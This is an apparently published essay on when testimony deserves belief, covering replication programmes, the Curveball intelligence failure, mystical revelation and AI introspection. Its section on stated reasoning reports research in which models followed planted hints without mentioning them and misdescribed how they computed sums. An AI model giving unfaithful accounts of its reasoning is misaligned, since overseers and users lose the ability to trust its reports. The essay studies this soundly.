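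Lipton makes a similar point about much smaller experiments. A chemist working alone relies on whoever labelled the bottles, and she accepts most theories and almost all data because of what others have told her. Someone who took the Royal Society's motto literally would have to reject nearly all of this. Ellerton (2016), in *Whose word should you respect in any debate on science?*, complains that people who deny human-caused climate change use the motto this way.

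Hardwig went further in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). He argued that trust is often more basic than data or arguments, because a scientist has other people's data and arguments only if she trusts those people. He thought peer review and replication did not remove the need for trust, because referees seldom see enough to detect a careful fraud, researchers seldom repeat one another's work, and the checkers have to be honest too.

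This seems right about each scientist. They all have to rely on others, and so does the newspaper reader. But she might not have to rely on the particular people who tested the drug. If their rivals would probably have exposed a false result, she can rely on the rivals instead, without knowing who they are.

### How other people's checks could help

Other people's checks can help someone who never checks anything, because they remove false claims from circulation and deter people from making them.

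Suppose researchers publish 100 claims, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. Other researchers test half of them, chosen at random. Their tests never reject a true claim and catch four out of five false ones, and everyone learns which claims failed. On average, this testing removes 12 of the 30 false claims.

| Claims | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims at the start | 70 | 30 | 70% |
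| Tested and passed | 35 | 3 | 92% |
| Never tested | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| All claims still standing | 70 | 18 | 80% |

A reader who knows only that a claim has not been removed should be about 80% confident of it, although she has tested nothing herself. If she learns that it passed a test, she should be 92% confident. If she learns that nobody has tested it, she should go back to 70%, because removing other false claims doesn't make an untested claim more likely to be true.

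Even the rise from 70% to 80% depends on what the researchers do. If they test one claim in fifty, it almost vanishes. If they test half but leave half of the failures unpublished, only six false claims disappear, and the reader should be about 74% confident. She should be no more confident if the testers publish everything but share the original researchers' mistake half the time, perhaps because both groups use the same faulty blood-pressure monitor.

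The value of independence is easiest to see when the sources are poor. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence analysis, describes a hypothetical informant who cannot remember a seven-digit code and blurts out a guess. That guess is worthless alone, but if a second informant who has had no contact with the first blurts out the same number, the chance of a coincidental match is only one in ten million. The analyst would still have to rule out a common origin. If both informants were thinking of a well-known taxi firm's number, for example, their agreement would not be evidence about the code.

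Deterrence, unlike removal, can make even untested claims more reliable. If fear of exposure stopped ten of the thirty false claims from appearing, a reader could be 78% confident in a claim she knew was untested. Deterrence can also work when checks are rare. If a tram ticket costs £3 and the fine for travelling without one is £100, inspecting one passenger in twenty makes fare dodging cost £5 a trip on average, even though most dodgers are not caught on any given day.

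Being caught inventing data can end a scientist's career, so even a small risk of it may deter people. But a failed replication usually does much less harm to the original researcher, because other people can't tell from it whether she was dishonest, careless or unlucky. Fear of being caught also doesn't prevent mistakes that people don't know they are making. I expect deterrence to work better against fraud than against small samples and hopeful analysis, which are probably more common causes of wrong results.

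### What happened when researchers checked

Psychologists made the first large attempt to measure how often published results can be replicated. The Open Science Collaboration, in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three journals' 2008 issues, using the original materials where it could. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the average effect in the replications was half as large.

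The largest recent evidence comes from SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers and funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. As part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 well-known journals, in fields from economics to education. The tests used new data, or existing data that the original papers had not used, and other experts reviewed the plans in advance. Most of the replications were large enough that they were very likely to detect an effect of the size first reported.

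With each paper counted equally, 49% replicated, meaning that the replication gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the share of variation that the two measurements have in common (the square of the correlation) fell from about 6% to 1%.

These results do not show that half of the original claims were false. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or differ from the original study in a way nobody realised would matter. Tyner and colleagues also chose only positive results, which tend to shrink on a second test because some looked positive partly by luck. The success rate also depends on the standard used to judge success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 standards. The highest figure came from pooling the original and new data, so it was not an independent test. A successful replication does not prove a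 claim right either, because both studies may share a flaw.

Still, all of these claims were published in prominent journals and could be tested from the day they appeared. Someone who knew only that would have had little better than an even chance of picking one that replicated. Testing more of them would also take a lot of work. Even with hundreds of researchers, SCORE completed replications for only 164 of the 1,500 papers it had marked as eligible.

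The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, took more care than most to keep its checkers independent. It sent laboratories instructions for repeating published experiments without saying where the experiments came from or what they had found, so the laboratories could not steer towards the original results, even unconsciously. Of the 45 experiments with usable replications, between 20% and 44% were successfully replicated, depending on the standard for success. But the laboratories carried out 143 replications, and a committee that could not see the results judged only 90 of them valid. Checkers also make mistakes, so a reader who hears that a claim failed a check may need to know whether anyone reviewed the check.

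Nobody can check the checkers' work when they keep it to themselves. The Open Science Collaboration mentions two industrial laboratories that had tried to repeat landmark findings in cell biology. One succeeded in 11% of cases and the other in 25%, but neither gave details of the studies, methods or results. People who doubted the published biology because of these reports were taking the companies' word for it.

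### Could be checked and has been checked

A claim in a journal may look as if anyone with the right training could check it, even when they can't. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals, and also wrote to authors to ask for it. They obtained the authors' data for 144 papers, or 24%. Anyone wanting to repeat the analysis in the other 76% would usually have had to work without the authors' data. In the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, data were available for 54% of papers in political science and 3% in education.

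Anyone with the data can rerun the original analysis, which is a much easier test than running a new study. Of the 143 papers the team could assess, reruns matched the published figures exactly for 54% and at least closely for 74%. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the share that matched at least closely was 91% where authors had shared both data and computer code, but 38% where the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

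The comparison cannot separate three possible explanations. Researchers who expect scrutiny may be more careful, as Merton would have predicted. Careful researchers may also be more willing to share. And a team that has to guess how the authors prepared their data will often get a different answer, even if the authors made no mistakes.

Journals can require authors to share data and code, and can check that they do. Brodeur and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, studied 110 articles from 12 leading journals with this requirement. Most of these journals also employ a data editor, who enforces the rule and reruns the analyses before publication. The share of papers with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during this time, much of the improvement came within a year.

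Independent teams reproduced about 85% of the results in these articles. Brodeur and colleagues warn that this may be an upper bound, because they did not choose the papers at random and the journals are unusually strict. An earlier version of the study, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reported coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, all accepted by prominent journals. Readers could not have found these errors in the printed articles.

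The teams also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same data, and 72% of the significant results stayed significant and in the same direction. More experienced teams found fewer results that held up. It is more likely that they were better at finding problems than that they picked weaker papers, since experienced researchers were less likely to say they had chosen a paper because they doubted it. If so, a check that finds nothing wrong is stronger evidence when the checker is skilled.

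It also matters what they checked. The Center for Open Science reports that different measures of a paper's credibility were only weakly related across SCORE. A paper whose figures come out the same when someone reruns the analysis on the original data may still fail when someone collects new data. So "has been checked" is nearly as vague as "could be checked" unless the reader knows which test the claim passed.

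Readers who can't wait for a replication may do fairly well by asking experts what they expect. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human predictions were at best 76% and 78% accurate at identifying which claims would replicate. Three automated methods did not identify them consistently, but the programme began in 2019, and newer AI systems might do better. An expert's forecast gives the reader information that the mere possibility of a check does not, though it is not independent confirmation.

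### A source nobody could question

In all these cases the evidence was open to at least some outsiders, or could have been. But governments often ask people to believe claims whose evidence they keep secret. On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. He cited an eyewitness, an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one and had been there when an accident killed several workers in 1998. Powell's listeners could not question the man, whom American intelligence agencies called Curveball, or even learn his name.

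Hardly any Americans could question him either. He had sought asylum in Germany, whose intelligence service interviewed him and passed on what he said but would not give its American counterpart direct access to him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly a hundred reports of his claims without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth.

In a March 2005 report, a presidential commission chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that virtually all of the intelligence about mobile laboratories had come from Curveball, and that he had made it up. Travel records showed that he had not been in Iraq at the time of the accident. Before the war, satellite pictures had shown a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts had attributed this to Iraqi deception. The commission thought the analysts gave his stories too much weight because the stories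 fitted what they already believed.

Some checks had been done, but the results did not reach the people who needed them. Some CIA officers doubted Curveball before the speech, and nobody told Powell. Another source he used to support the claim had already been named as a fabricator in an official warning, but the agency responsible had not withdrawn the source's reports, so analysts kept using them. Unpublished failed replications cause the same problem, though in this case many of the people who could have found the results worked for the same government.

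The number of agencies involved may also have made the claim look better supported than it was. *From Unreliable Sources* distinguishes passing information on from confirming it. If someone who preserves 90% of what he hears repeats a report that is 50% reliable, the result is 45% reliable. Passing Curveball's story through more offices did not make it more likely to be true. The essay also argues that analysts believed some trusted sources' claims about Iraq, including those about the mobile laboratories, without asking how plausible the claims were to begin with. Their broader suspicion of Iraq had been reasonable, since Iraq had used weapons of mass destruction before, but they failed to revise it as contrary evidence came in.

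### What secrecy can allow

Intelligence services have good reasons to hide their sources. If Curveball had been honest, naming him could have put him or his relatives in danger. It would also have shown Iraq where it had a leak, and might have discouraged other people from coming forward. Researchers who hold patients' records have similar reasons for not publishing them. Miske and colleagues found 11 papers, all in economics, whose authors said ethical or legal restrictions prevented them from sharing data.

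Refusing to believe anything based on secret evidence would also be a mistake. *From Unreliable Sources* notes that Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who warned it of Egypt's plan to attack in 1973. Those warnings were right, though the public could not have checked them any more than it could check Curveball's story.

A partial solution is to show the evidence to a few outsiders who can keep a secret, such as judges, legislators or scientists with security clearance. A company could similarly withhold an AI-written proof but let a committee of mathematicians read it. The public still has to trust the reviewers, as Hardwig would point out, but it no longer depends only on the people who made the claim.

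How much this helps depends on the reviewers. Suppose a listener is 70% confident of a government's claim. If the reviewers would approve any true claim but only one false claim in five, their approval could raise her confidence to 92%, as a successful test did in the earlier example. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that they would approve anything the government showed them, their approval should raise it only to about 85%.

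The American analysts in Curveball's case had clearance, but they also needed to meet him, or at least to hear from the people who doubted him. Reviewers who read only a summary written by the agency that believed him would probably have approved a false claim about as readily as a true one, so their approval should have left the listener at 70%. Reviewers would also have needed to be free to say publicly that they disagreed, even if they couldn't explain why. A later inquiry can establish what went wrong, and the prospect of one may make some officials more careful, but the Silberman–Robb commission didn't report until two years after the invasion.

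## Can a source be an authority on what only it can observe?

A legislator with security clearance can read a secret file, but a doctor has no way to feel a patient's extra heartbeats as she feels them. Philosophers say that she has privileged access to the feeling. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains privileged access as a way of knowing one's own mental states that differs from how others know them. If this makes her an authority on the feeling, nobody else could show her to be wrong by observing it directly. The oldest disputes about such authority concern people who said that God had spoken to them.

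### Revelation at first and second hand

John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, used the word "enthusiasm" for groundless confidence in private inspiration. Boespflug and Pasnau's *Locke on Enthusiasm* dates his chapter on it to the fourth edition of 1700. Locke accepted that God can enlighten a mind directly, but he asked what a person who feels enlightened perceives. He may perceive that a proposition is true, as he would with one in Euclid, and then he needs no revelation. Or he may perceive that God put the proposition into his mind. Feeling strongly that it is true is neither of these perceptions. Locke complained that enthusiasts believed something firmly because they thought God had revealed it, and took their firm belief as proof that he had. He pointed out that St Paul was just as confident when he persecuted Christians.

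Locke wanted people who felt inspired by God to have evidence besides the feeling. Moses, for example, saw a bush burn without being consumed, and God gave him a miracle to perform with his rod to convince others. Locke thought people had to use reason to judge whether a message came from God, but did not have to prove the message itself by reason.

A miracle can convince the people who see it, but everyone else has only a report that it happened. In *The Age of Reason* (1794), Thomas Paine granted that God could reveal something to one person, but argued that it would be hearsay to everyone who learned of it from that person, so they would have no obligation to believe it. He noted that the Israelites had only Moses's word that God gave him the commandments, and that he himself had only some historian's word that Moses had said so.

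A claim can have value even when we have only someone's word for it, as the case of the sailor's widow showed. But Paine's argument does show that the recipient of a revelation and the hearer have different evidence, and the difference can be enormous. Suppose a listener thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that God has dictated laws to a particular stranger. She is sure that a genuine recipient would announce it, and thinks that one in fifty people like him who had received nothing would announce it anyway, out of delusion or ambition. His announcement is then 50 times as likely if it is true, but it raises her probability only to about 0.5%. If the stranger really did see a bush burn without being consumed, he could reasonably be much more confident than she is.

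Paine also held that if everyone must believe something, the evidence for it should be equal for all. He argued that Jesus could have ascended in full view of Jerusalem, but by his count no more than eight or nine people said they saw it. Paine therefore claimed the same right to doubt as the apostle Thomas. His rule is too strict for belief in general, because under it a jury could never convict on the word of two witnesses. It is more plausible as a limit on what people may require others to believe.

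William James argued in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) that well-developed mystical states usually are, and have the right to be, "absolutely authoritative" for the people who have them, but that nobody else has a duty to accept them uncritically. He added that these states show ordinary reasoning consciousness to be only one kind of consciousness, so outsiders may ignore what mystics report but can't rule it out.

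James defended the mystic's right to believe by comparing mystical states to the senses. He argued that our ordinary beliefs rest on things that seemed directly present to us, and so do the mystic's. Locke would have answered that the mystic still needs some sign that the experience comes from God. James himself gave a reason to require one. He observed that people with paranoid delusions also hear voices and find immense importance in small events, and he thought that these states and religious ones come from the same region of the mind. He wrote that we must sift and test whatever comes from there, and it is hard to see why the mystic should be exempt.

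What an experience was like is a separate question from what caused it. The heart patient is the best authority on whether her extra beats feel like a thud, but the recording is a better source on whether they began in the lower chambers of her heart. Similarly, a mystic is the best authority on whether she felt united with something vast. If she says that it was God, she is making a claim about the cause, and having had the experience gives her no special access to that.

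### Mystics as witnesses

Mystics might reply that they are unlikely all to be wrong, since so many of them, in different places, have reported the same thing. James thought this agreement established at most a weak presumption in their favor. It comes partly from selection, since religious schools preserve the experiences that fit their traditions. Looking more widely, he found Christian ascetics and Christian libertines, and Indian schools that disagreed about whether reality is one thing or two. He concluded that the mystical feeling has no definite intellectual content and can attach itself to almost any philosophy. Even where mystics do agree, their reports may not be independent. A nun who has read Teresa of Ávila knows what a vision is supposed to be like, and this may shape what she reports.

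Richard Swinburne made a stronger case for believing mystics in *The Existence of God* (1979). By his principle of credulity, if a thing seems to someone to be present, it probably is, unless there are special reasons for doubt, such as evidence that the person was drunk or that the thing was probably somewhere else. Swinburne argued that without some such principle we could not trust our senses either. By his principle of testimony, other people's experiences are probably as they report them. Together the two principles entitle an outsider to believe, by default, that the mystic perceived God.

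Michael Martin objected that the principle should also work in reverse. To many people who have looked for God, it seems that no God is there. Swinburne answered that a thing's seeming absent counts as evidence only when we have reason to think we would perceive it if it were present. A person who sees no table in a well-lit room has good evidence that there isn't one, but nobody knows the conditions under which God would appear. This is fair, though it also means nobody knows when a vision of God should make us suspicious.

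Conflicting revelations are a more serious difficulty. Locke pointed out that if strong conviction proved that a belief came from God, God would be the father of "opposite and contradictory lights". If ten equally sincere visionaries each report a message that contradicts the other nine, at most one of them is right. Whatever produced the messages is then reliable at most 10% of the time, and a listener with no reason to favor one visionary over another should give no single message a probability above 10%. Swinburne's best reply is that most such conflicts concern details. The ten may all have met the same being and described it in the language of their own religions. This reply defends the vague claim that some greater reality exists, but not the specific doctrines that prophets usually want others to accept.

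William Alston, in *Perceiving God* (1991), defended the visionary's right to go on believing despite the conflict. He argued that it is rational to keep using sense perception even though nobody can show that it is reliable without relying on it at some point. Christians who form beliefs about God from experience also follow an established practice, with its own ways of rejecting mistakes, such as comparing an experience with scripture and asking whether it makes the person more loving. Alston conceded that rival religions weaken these Christians' justification, but he thought it rational for them to continue because they have no neutral way to decide which practice is best.

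Even if Alston is right, his argument helps people inside a practice much more than those outside it. The Christian checks he described assume that Christian scripture is sound, which a Buddhist has no reason to accept. People of any religion, by contrast, can use their own sight and touch to check what others see and feel. 1000-Word Philosophy's *William James on Mystical Experience* (2024) describes a similar and common objection to James, that other people cannot check for themselves whether the mystic was right.

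### Sorting cards for the blind

People can test an ability without having it. Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion Course Notes* compare mystics to a few people who gain sight in a world where almost everyone is blind. The blind people might think them crazy, but could also run an experiment to test whether they can see.

Suppose the blind community prepares 20 cards that feel and smell the same, each in a holder with a raised number. Two people who say they can see go into separate rooms. Each in turn receives the cards, in a different order, and sorts them into red and green. If both were guessing at random, the chance that they would agree on all 20 cards would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The community can run this test without anyone else knowing which cards are red.

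The figure depends on how they guess. If both called nine cards in ten red out of habit, they would agree on any one card 82% of the time, and on all 20 in about one test in fifty. The community could prevent this by telling them to sort the cards into two piles of ten. There are 184,756 ways to do that, so they would still be very unlikely to agree by luck.

The test rules out only luck, however many cards they sort. Suppose a sceptic starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that the two can see and one in a thousand that they have found a way to cheat. If they then agree perfectly, she would find these explanations equally likely. More cards would barely help her decide between them, but she could guard against cheating by choosing the cards herself or searching the rooms for a speaking tube.

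If these precautions rule out trickery, the community has learned that both people can tell the cards apart by some property that the others can't detect. It could sensibly ask them which fruit is ripe. But it still doesn't know what seeing is like, or whether red looks the same to both of them. One person's red might look like the other's green, and they would still sort the cards identically if they had learned to use the words in the same way.

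An equivalent test for mystics is hard to think of. Two of them, kept apart, would have to agree on something specific that they could not have learned in an ordinary way. Alston could reasonably reply that failing such a test would prove little, because God, unlike a pack of cards, does not appear on demand. But outsiders would still lack the kind of evidence that persuaded the blind.

### How well people know themselves

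We usually believe what people say about their own minds without testing them first. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) summarises the traditional reason, which is that a person perceives her own mental states directly, while others have to infer them from what she says and does and so have more chances to be wrong.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people can be badly wrong about why they act as they do. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen based on the knit or workmanship, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it had not.

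Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation make a plausible guess about the cause rather than finding it by introspection, and that an outsider who knows the same circumstances would usually make the same guess. This doesn't undermine the patient's report of a thud, since Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know privately what they are sensing or attending to. But if she says stress brings on the extra beats, her doctor should treat this as a hypothesis.

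### Can AI systems observe themselves?

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests a test for AI systems. A model with privileged access to its own states should describe them better than another model that has seen the same evidence. Felix Binder and colleagues tried this in 2024 by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and another to predict the first from a record of its behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it had information the record did not contain.

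The model could have been simulating its own answer instead of observing itself, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) and Binder's group had acknowledged. Similarly, a person can work out how she would answer a question about the capital of France by thinking "Paris", without examining her memory.

Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage for self-reports when they asked models about grammar. Language models assign probabilities to sentences, so researchers can compare what a model says about a sentence with the probability it assigns. According to the survey, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found that models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models largely explained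 the apparent advantage of self-reports.

Another test asked models to write a sentence and then report whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. A correct answer need not come from access to the setting, because models generally answer "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains, a different model that reads the same request and sentence can judge the temperature just as accurately. Song and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), under which a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgment an outsider could make with the same amount of computing or less.

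Lindsey took a different approach in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which first appeared in 2025 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He changed a model's internal state in a way that nobody could see from the text. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when he asked a model to talk about, say, bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference, which roughly represents bread, to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject a thought this way, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about.

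At the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so it could not have discovered the injection by reading its own answer. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also asked the model unrelated questions to which the answer was no, to check that injections did not make it say yes to everything.

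This makes a positive report much more informative than a denial. Suppose half of the trials include an injection. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, a positive report would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to about 87%. A denial would lower it only to about 45%, if we count every failure to detect an injection as a denial. These figures apply to the settings at which the model did best. In another test, Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, and found signs of introspection in only 2 of 50 trials.

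A correct report can also include invented details. The model described some injected thoughts as intense or unnaturally prominent, and sometimes claimed an emotional reaction. Lindsey could confirm that it had noticed something and named it correctly, but he couldn't check the rest.

Even naming the injected concept may involve little self-observation. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. About three-quarters of the wrong answers from one model, Qwen3, were "apple". If it had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong answers should have resembled the right one. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect only that something is unusual and then find a word for it. They compare this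 to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice something happening in their minds and then make up an explanation.

Injections also made Qwen3 agree with some very strange claims. Under one set of conditions, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that under the same conditions, so a general tendency to answer yes does not explain the whole effect. At many other layers, though, it was about as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which suggests that its answers there had little to do with introspection.

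*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic researchers, examines where the ability comes from. It reports that Google's Gemma 3 could not do the task before its training as an assistant. The table gives results from all three studies. Comparing the two columns for each model is better than comparing models with each other, because the settings differed and the Claude figure counts only responses that also gave a correct name.

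| Model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
| Qwen3 235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 54% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | up to 32% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Gemma 3 27B, trained as an assistant (Macar and colleagues) | 11% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before that training (Macar and colleagues) | about 40% | 42% |

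The untrained Gemma model claimed to notice injections more often than the trained one, but its claims were uninformative because it made them just as often when nothing had been injected. In another model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues traced the improvement to a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. So training can make self-reports more or less informative. Training can also hide an ability. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests, the model detected many more injections, with a smaller rise in false alarms.

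Singh and colleagues doubt that any of this is self-observation. In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection were also the trials in which the model's internal state was unusual, so the results could not show whether the model was reporting the injection or the unusual state. Singh and colleagues added trials in which an odd prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four downloadable models often reported these prompts as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers did not have access to Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

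Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as its own. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number became too large. The rule would detect many injections without any self-understanding. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where in the text it locates it. This is good evidence that the reports depend on something internal, but a complicated version of the simple rule would also fit these results.

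Someone deciding whether to believe a model's report about itself may not need to settle whether the model is really observing something inside itself. A thermometer's readings can be worth believing even though it doesn't observe anything. False alarms matter more, because a model that mistakes an odd prompt for tampering will mislead its users even if it does observe its own internal states.

### Does stated reasoning show why a model answered?

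Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader may take this text as an account of how the system reached its answer, much as the shoppers' remarks about knitting seemed to explain their choices.

Researchers test a model's account of its reasoning by influencing its answer and checking whether the account mentions the influence. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models became more likely to choose the first option in new questions, but their explanations did not mention its position. In 2025, Anthropic used a similar method on models trained specifically to reason in writing, adding a hint about the answer to each question. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models*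 also reports that models used planted hints but mentioned them in their reasoning less than half the time.

Models can also misdescribe how they do ordinary calculations. When Anthropic researchers examined how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59, they found that one set of components estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model said it had carried the one, as taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which were apparently not how it had learned to add.

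Later work suggests that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard to do without it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated earlier experiments but made the hidden influence harder to use, so that the models had to write out steps to use it. The influence then became visible in the text. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. We would expect the same of a person, who may need paper to do long division but not to copy an answer.

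Whether an AI system used the argument it gives doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know if the answer is correct and can follow the argument herself. But if she wants to know whether the system marked down a policy paper because of the name on the letterhead, the system's written reasons are testimony about itself, and she would do better to change the letterhead and ask again.

### Reports of experience

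AI systems sometimes say that they find a problem interesting or enjoy a conversation. We can't check these claims with Lindsey's method. He knew when a model should report the concept of bread because he had injected that concept himself, but nobody knows how to inject an experience into a machine or confirm that one is present.

The usual reason for discounting such statements is that the systems learned to talk from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings. Even a system with no experiences would therefore have learned to say that it found a problem interesting. Suppose a listener thinks that a system with experiences would claim to have them in 70% of suitable conversations, and one without them would do so in 65%. If she initially put the chance that the system had experiences at 10%, hearing it make this claim should raise her estimate only to about 10.7%. Developers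 can also train a system to claim or deny feelings, and it may then do so whether or not it has them.

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Gerol Petruzella argues that AI systems' training on human writing does not justify dismissing all their reports about their feelings. The systems also learned history from human writing, yet people believe them when they say that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. People also tend to believe a system that says it has no feelings, but if it says it has them, they attribute the statement to its training. Petruzella thinks this pattern lets people keep a comfortable conclusion, since admitting that AI systems have feelings might oblige us to treat them differently.

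The comparison with history is weak. When a user asks an AI system about a battle, the historians in its training data were writing about that same battle, so their evidence can reach her through the system. But people who wrote about their feelings were describing their own, not those of a machine that did not yet exist. Petruzella replies that nobody can trace human reports of pain back to external evidence either. We believe people because we suppose they have access to their own experience, and whether AI systems have such access is the point in dispute. But a listener also knows that she has feelings herself, and that other people resemble her in their bodies, their brains and how they learned to talk about pain. She has much less reason of this kind to believe a machine. Petruzella accepts that the resemblance matters, but asks which shared features make it matter and whether something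 without a body could have them.

Petruzella is right that denials deserve the same treatment as claims. If a system would say that it has no feelings whether or not it had any, its denial should not change anyone's mind. Human denials can also be wrong. Petruzella cites people with depersonalisation disorder, who may sincerely report feeling like automatons with no inner life, although they plainly still have experiences. A listener who gives no weight to a machine's claims or denials keeps the probability she started with, so she has not learned that the machine feels nothing.

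Petruzella recommends comparing a system's statements with its behaviour, design and internal activity, and deciding in advance what evidence would change one's mind. For example, Petruzella examines a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 described something like caring about a philosophical question. Claude wrote that it could not tell from the inside whether it was imitating human writing, whether training had given it real concerns, or whether its design produced them. Petruzella thinks that simple stories about training do not obviously predict such specific uncertainty. But people had discussed these possibilities in print for years, so a system could have learned to raise them just as it learned to write that it was interested.

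A system's reports of its feelings would be better evidence if it had never read about feelings. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed a test in which researchers keep a system from learning about consciousness and then see whether it arrives at the idea by itself. This would be difficult with a language model, because almost everything people write includes talk of wanting, hurting and noticing.

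## How much does a good record on checked claims say about unchecked ones?

Someone who has taken her car to the same garage for years can tell whether each repair worked, but not whether the brake pads the mechanic replaced and threw away were worn. She will probably believe him because he has been right so often about everything else, which may or may not be a good reason.

### What a novice can find out

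Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He called a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric to her, but she might still have five kinds of evidence about the experts: how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, how third parties rate their competence (including their degrees and licences), what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

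The first four kinds have obvious weaknesses. Answering every objection in a debate when the other expert leaves several unanswered is some sign of knowing more, but a well-coached witness can seem just as knowledgeable. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But an outsider will struggle to notice a bias that a whole field shares. How much a degree shows about someone's expertise depends on how reliable the experts who awarded it are.

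Goldman thought that past records might be the best evidence, although they raise a puzzle. A novice who can't judge statements in a field also seems unable to tell which of an expert's past statements were true. His answer is that novices can sometimes check a statement later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Almost nobody in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice who watches many such forecasts come true can conclude that the forecaster has a way of knowing these things, even if she never learns what it is. Repairs can provide the same kind of evidence, because a driver who could not have diagnosed the fault can see that the car now starts.

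Lucky guesses can also produce a good record. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, on average about one will get all ten right. Goldman points out that experts often have to find one answer among a great many, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. In such cases, guessing is a poor explanation of repeated success. A novice who has identified a few real experts by their records also has some reason to trust the people they train or recommend.

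### Followers with perfect records

Suppose an accurate forecaster has a hundred followers who repeat everything she says. Each of them has the same excellent record as she does, yet their agreement with her is worthless as evidence. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. When an expert makes a claim and a follower agrees, the odds that the claim is true change by a factor of

(probability that the expert makes the claim if it is true ÷ probability if it is false) × (probability that the follower then agrees if it is true ÷ probability if it is false)

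A follower who repeats everything the expert says agrees with her with probability 1 whether she is right or wrong, so the second fraction is 1. It is also 1 if he repeats 80% of her claims, as long as he is just as likely to repeat her mistakes as her correct claims.

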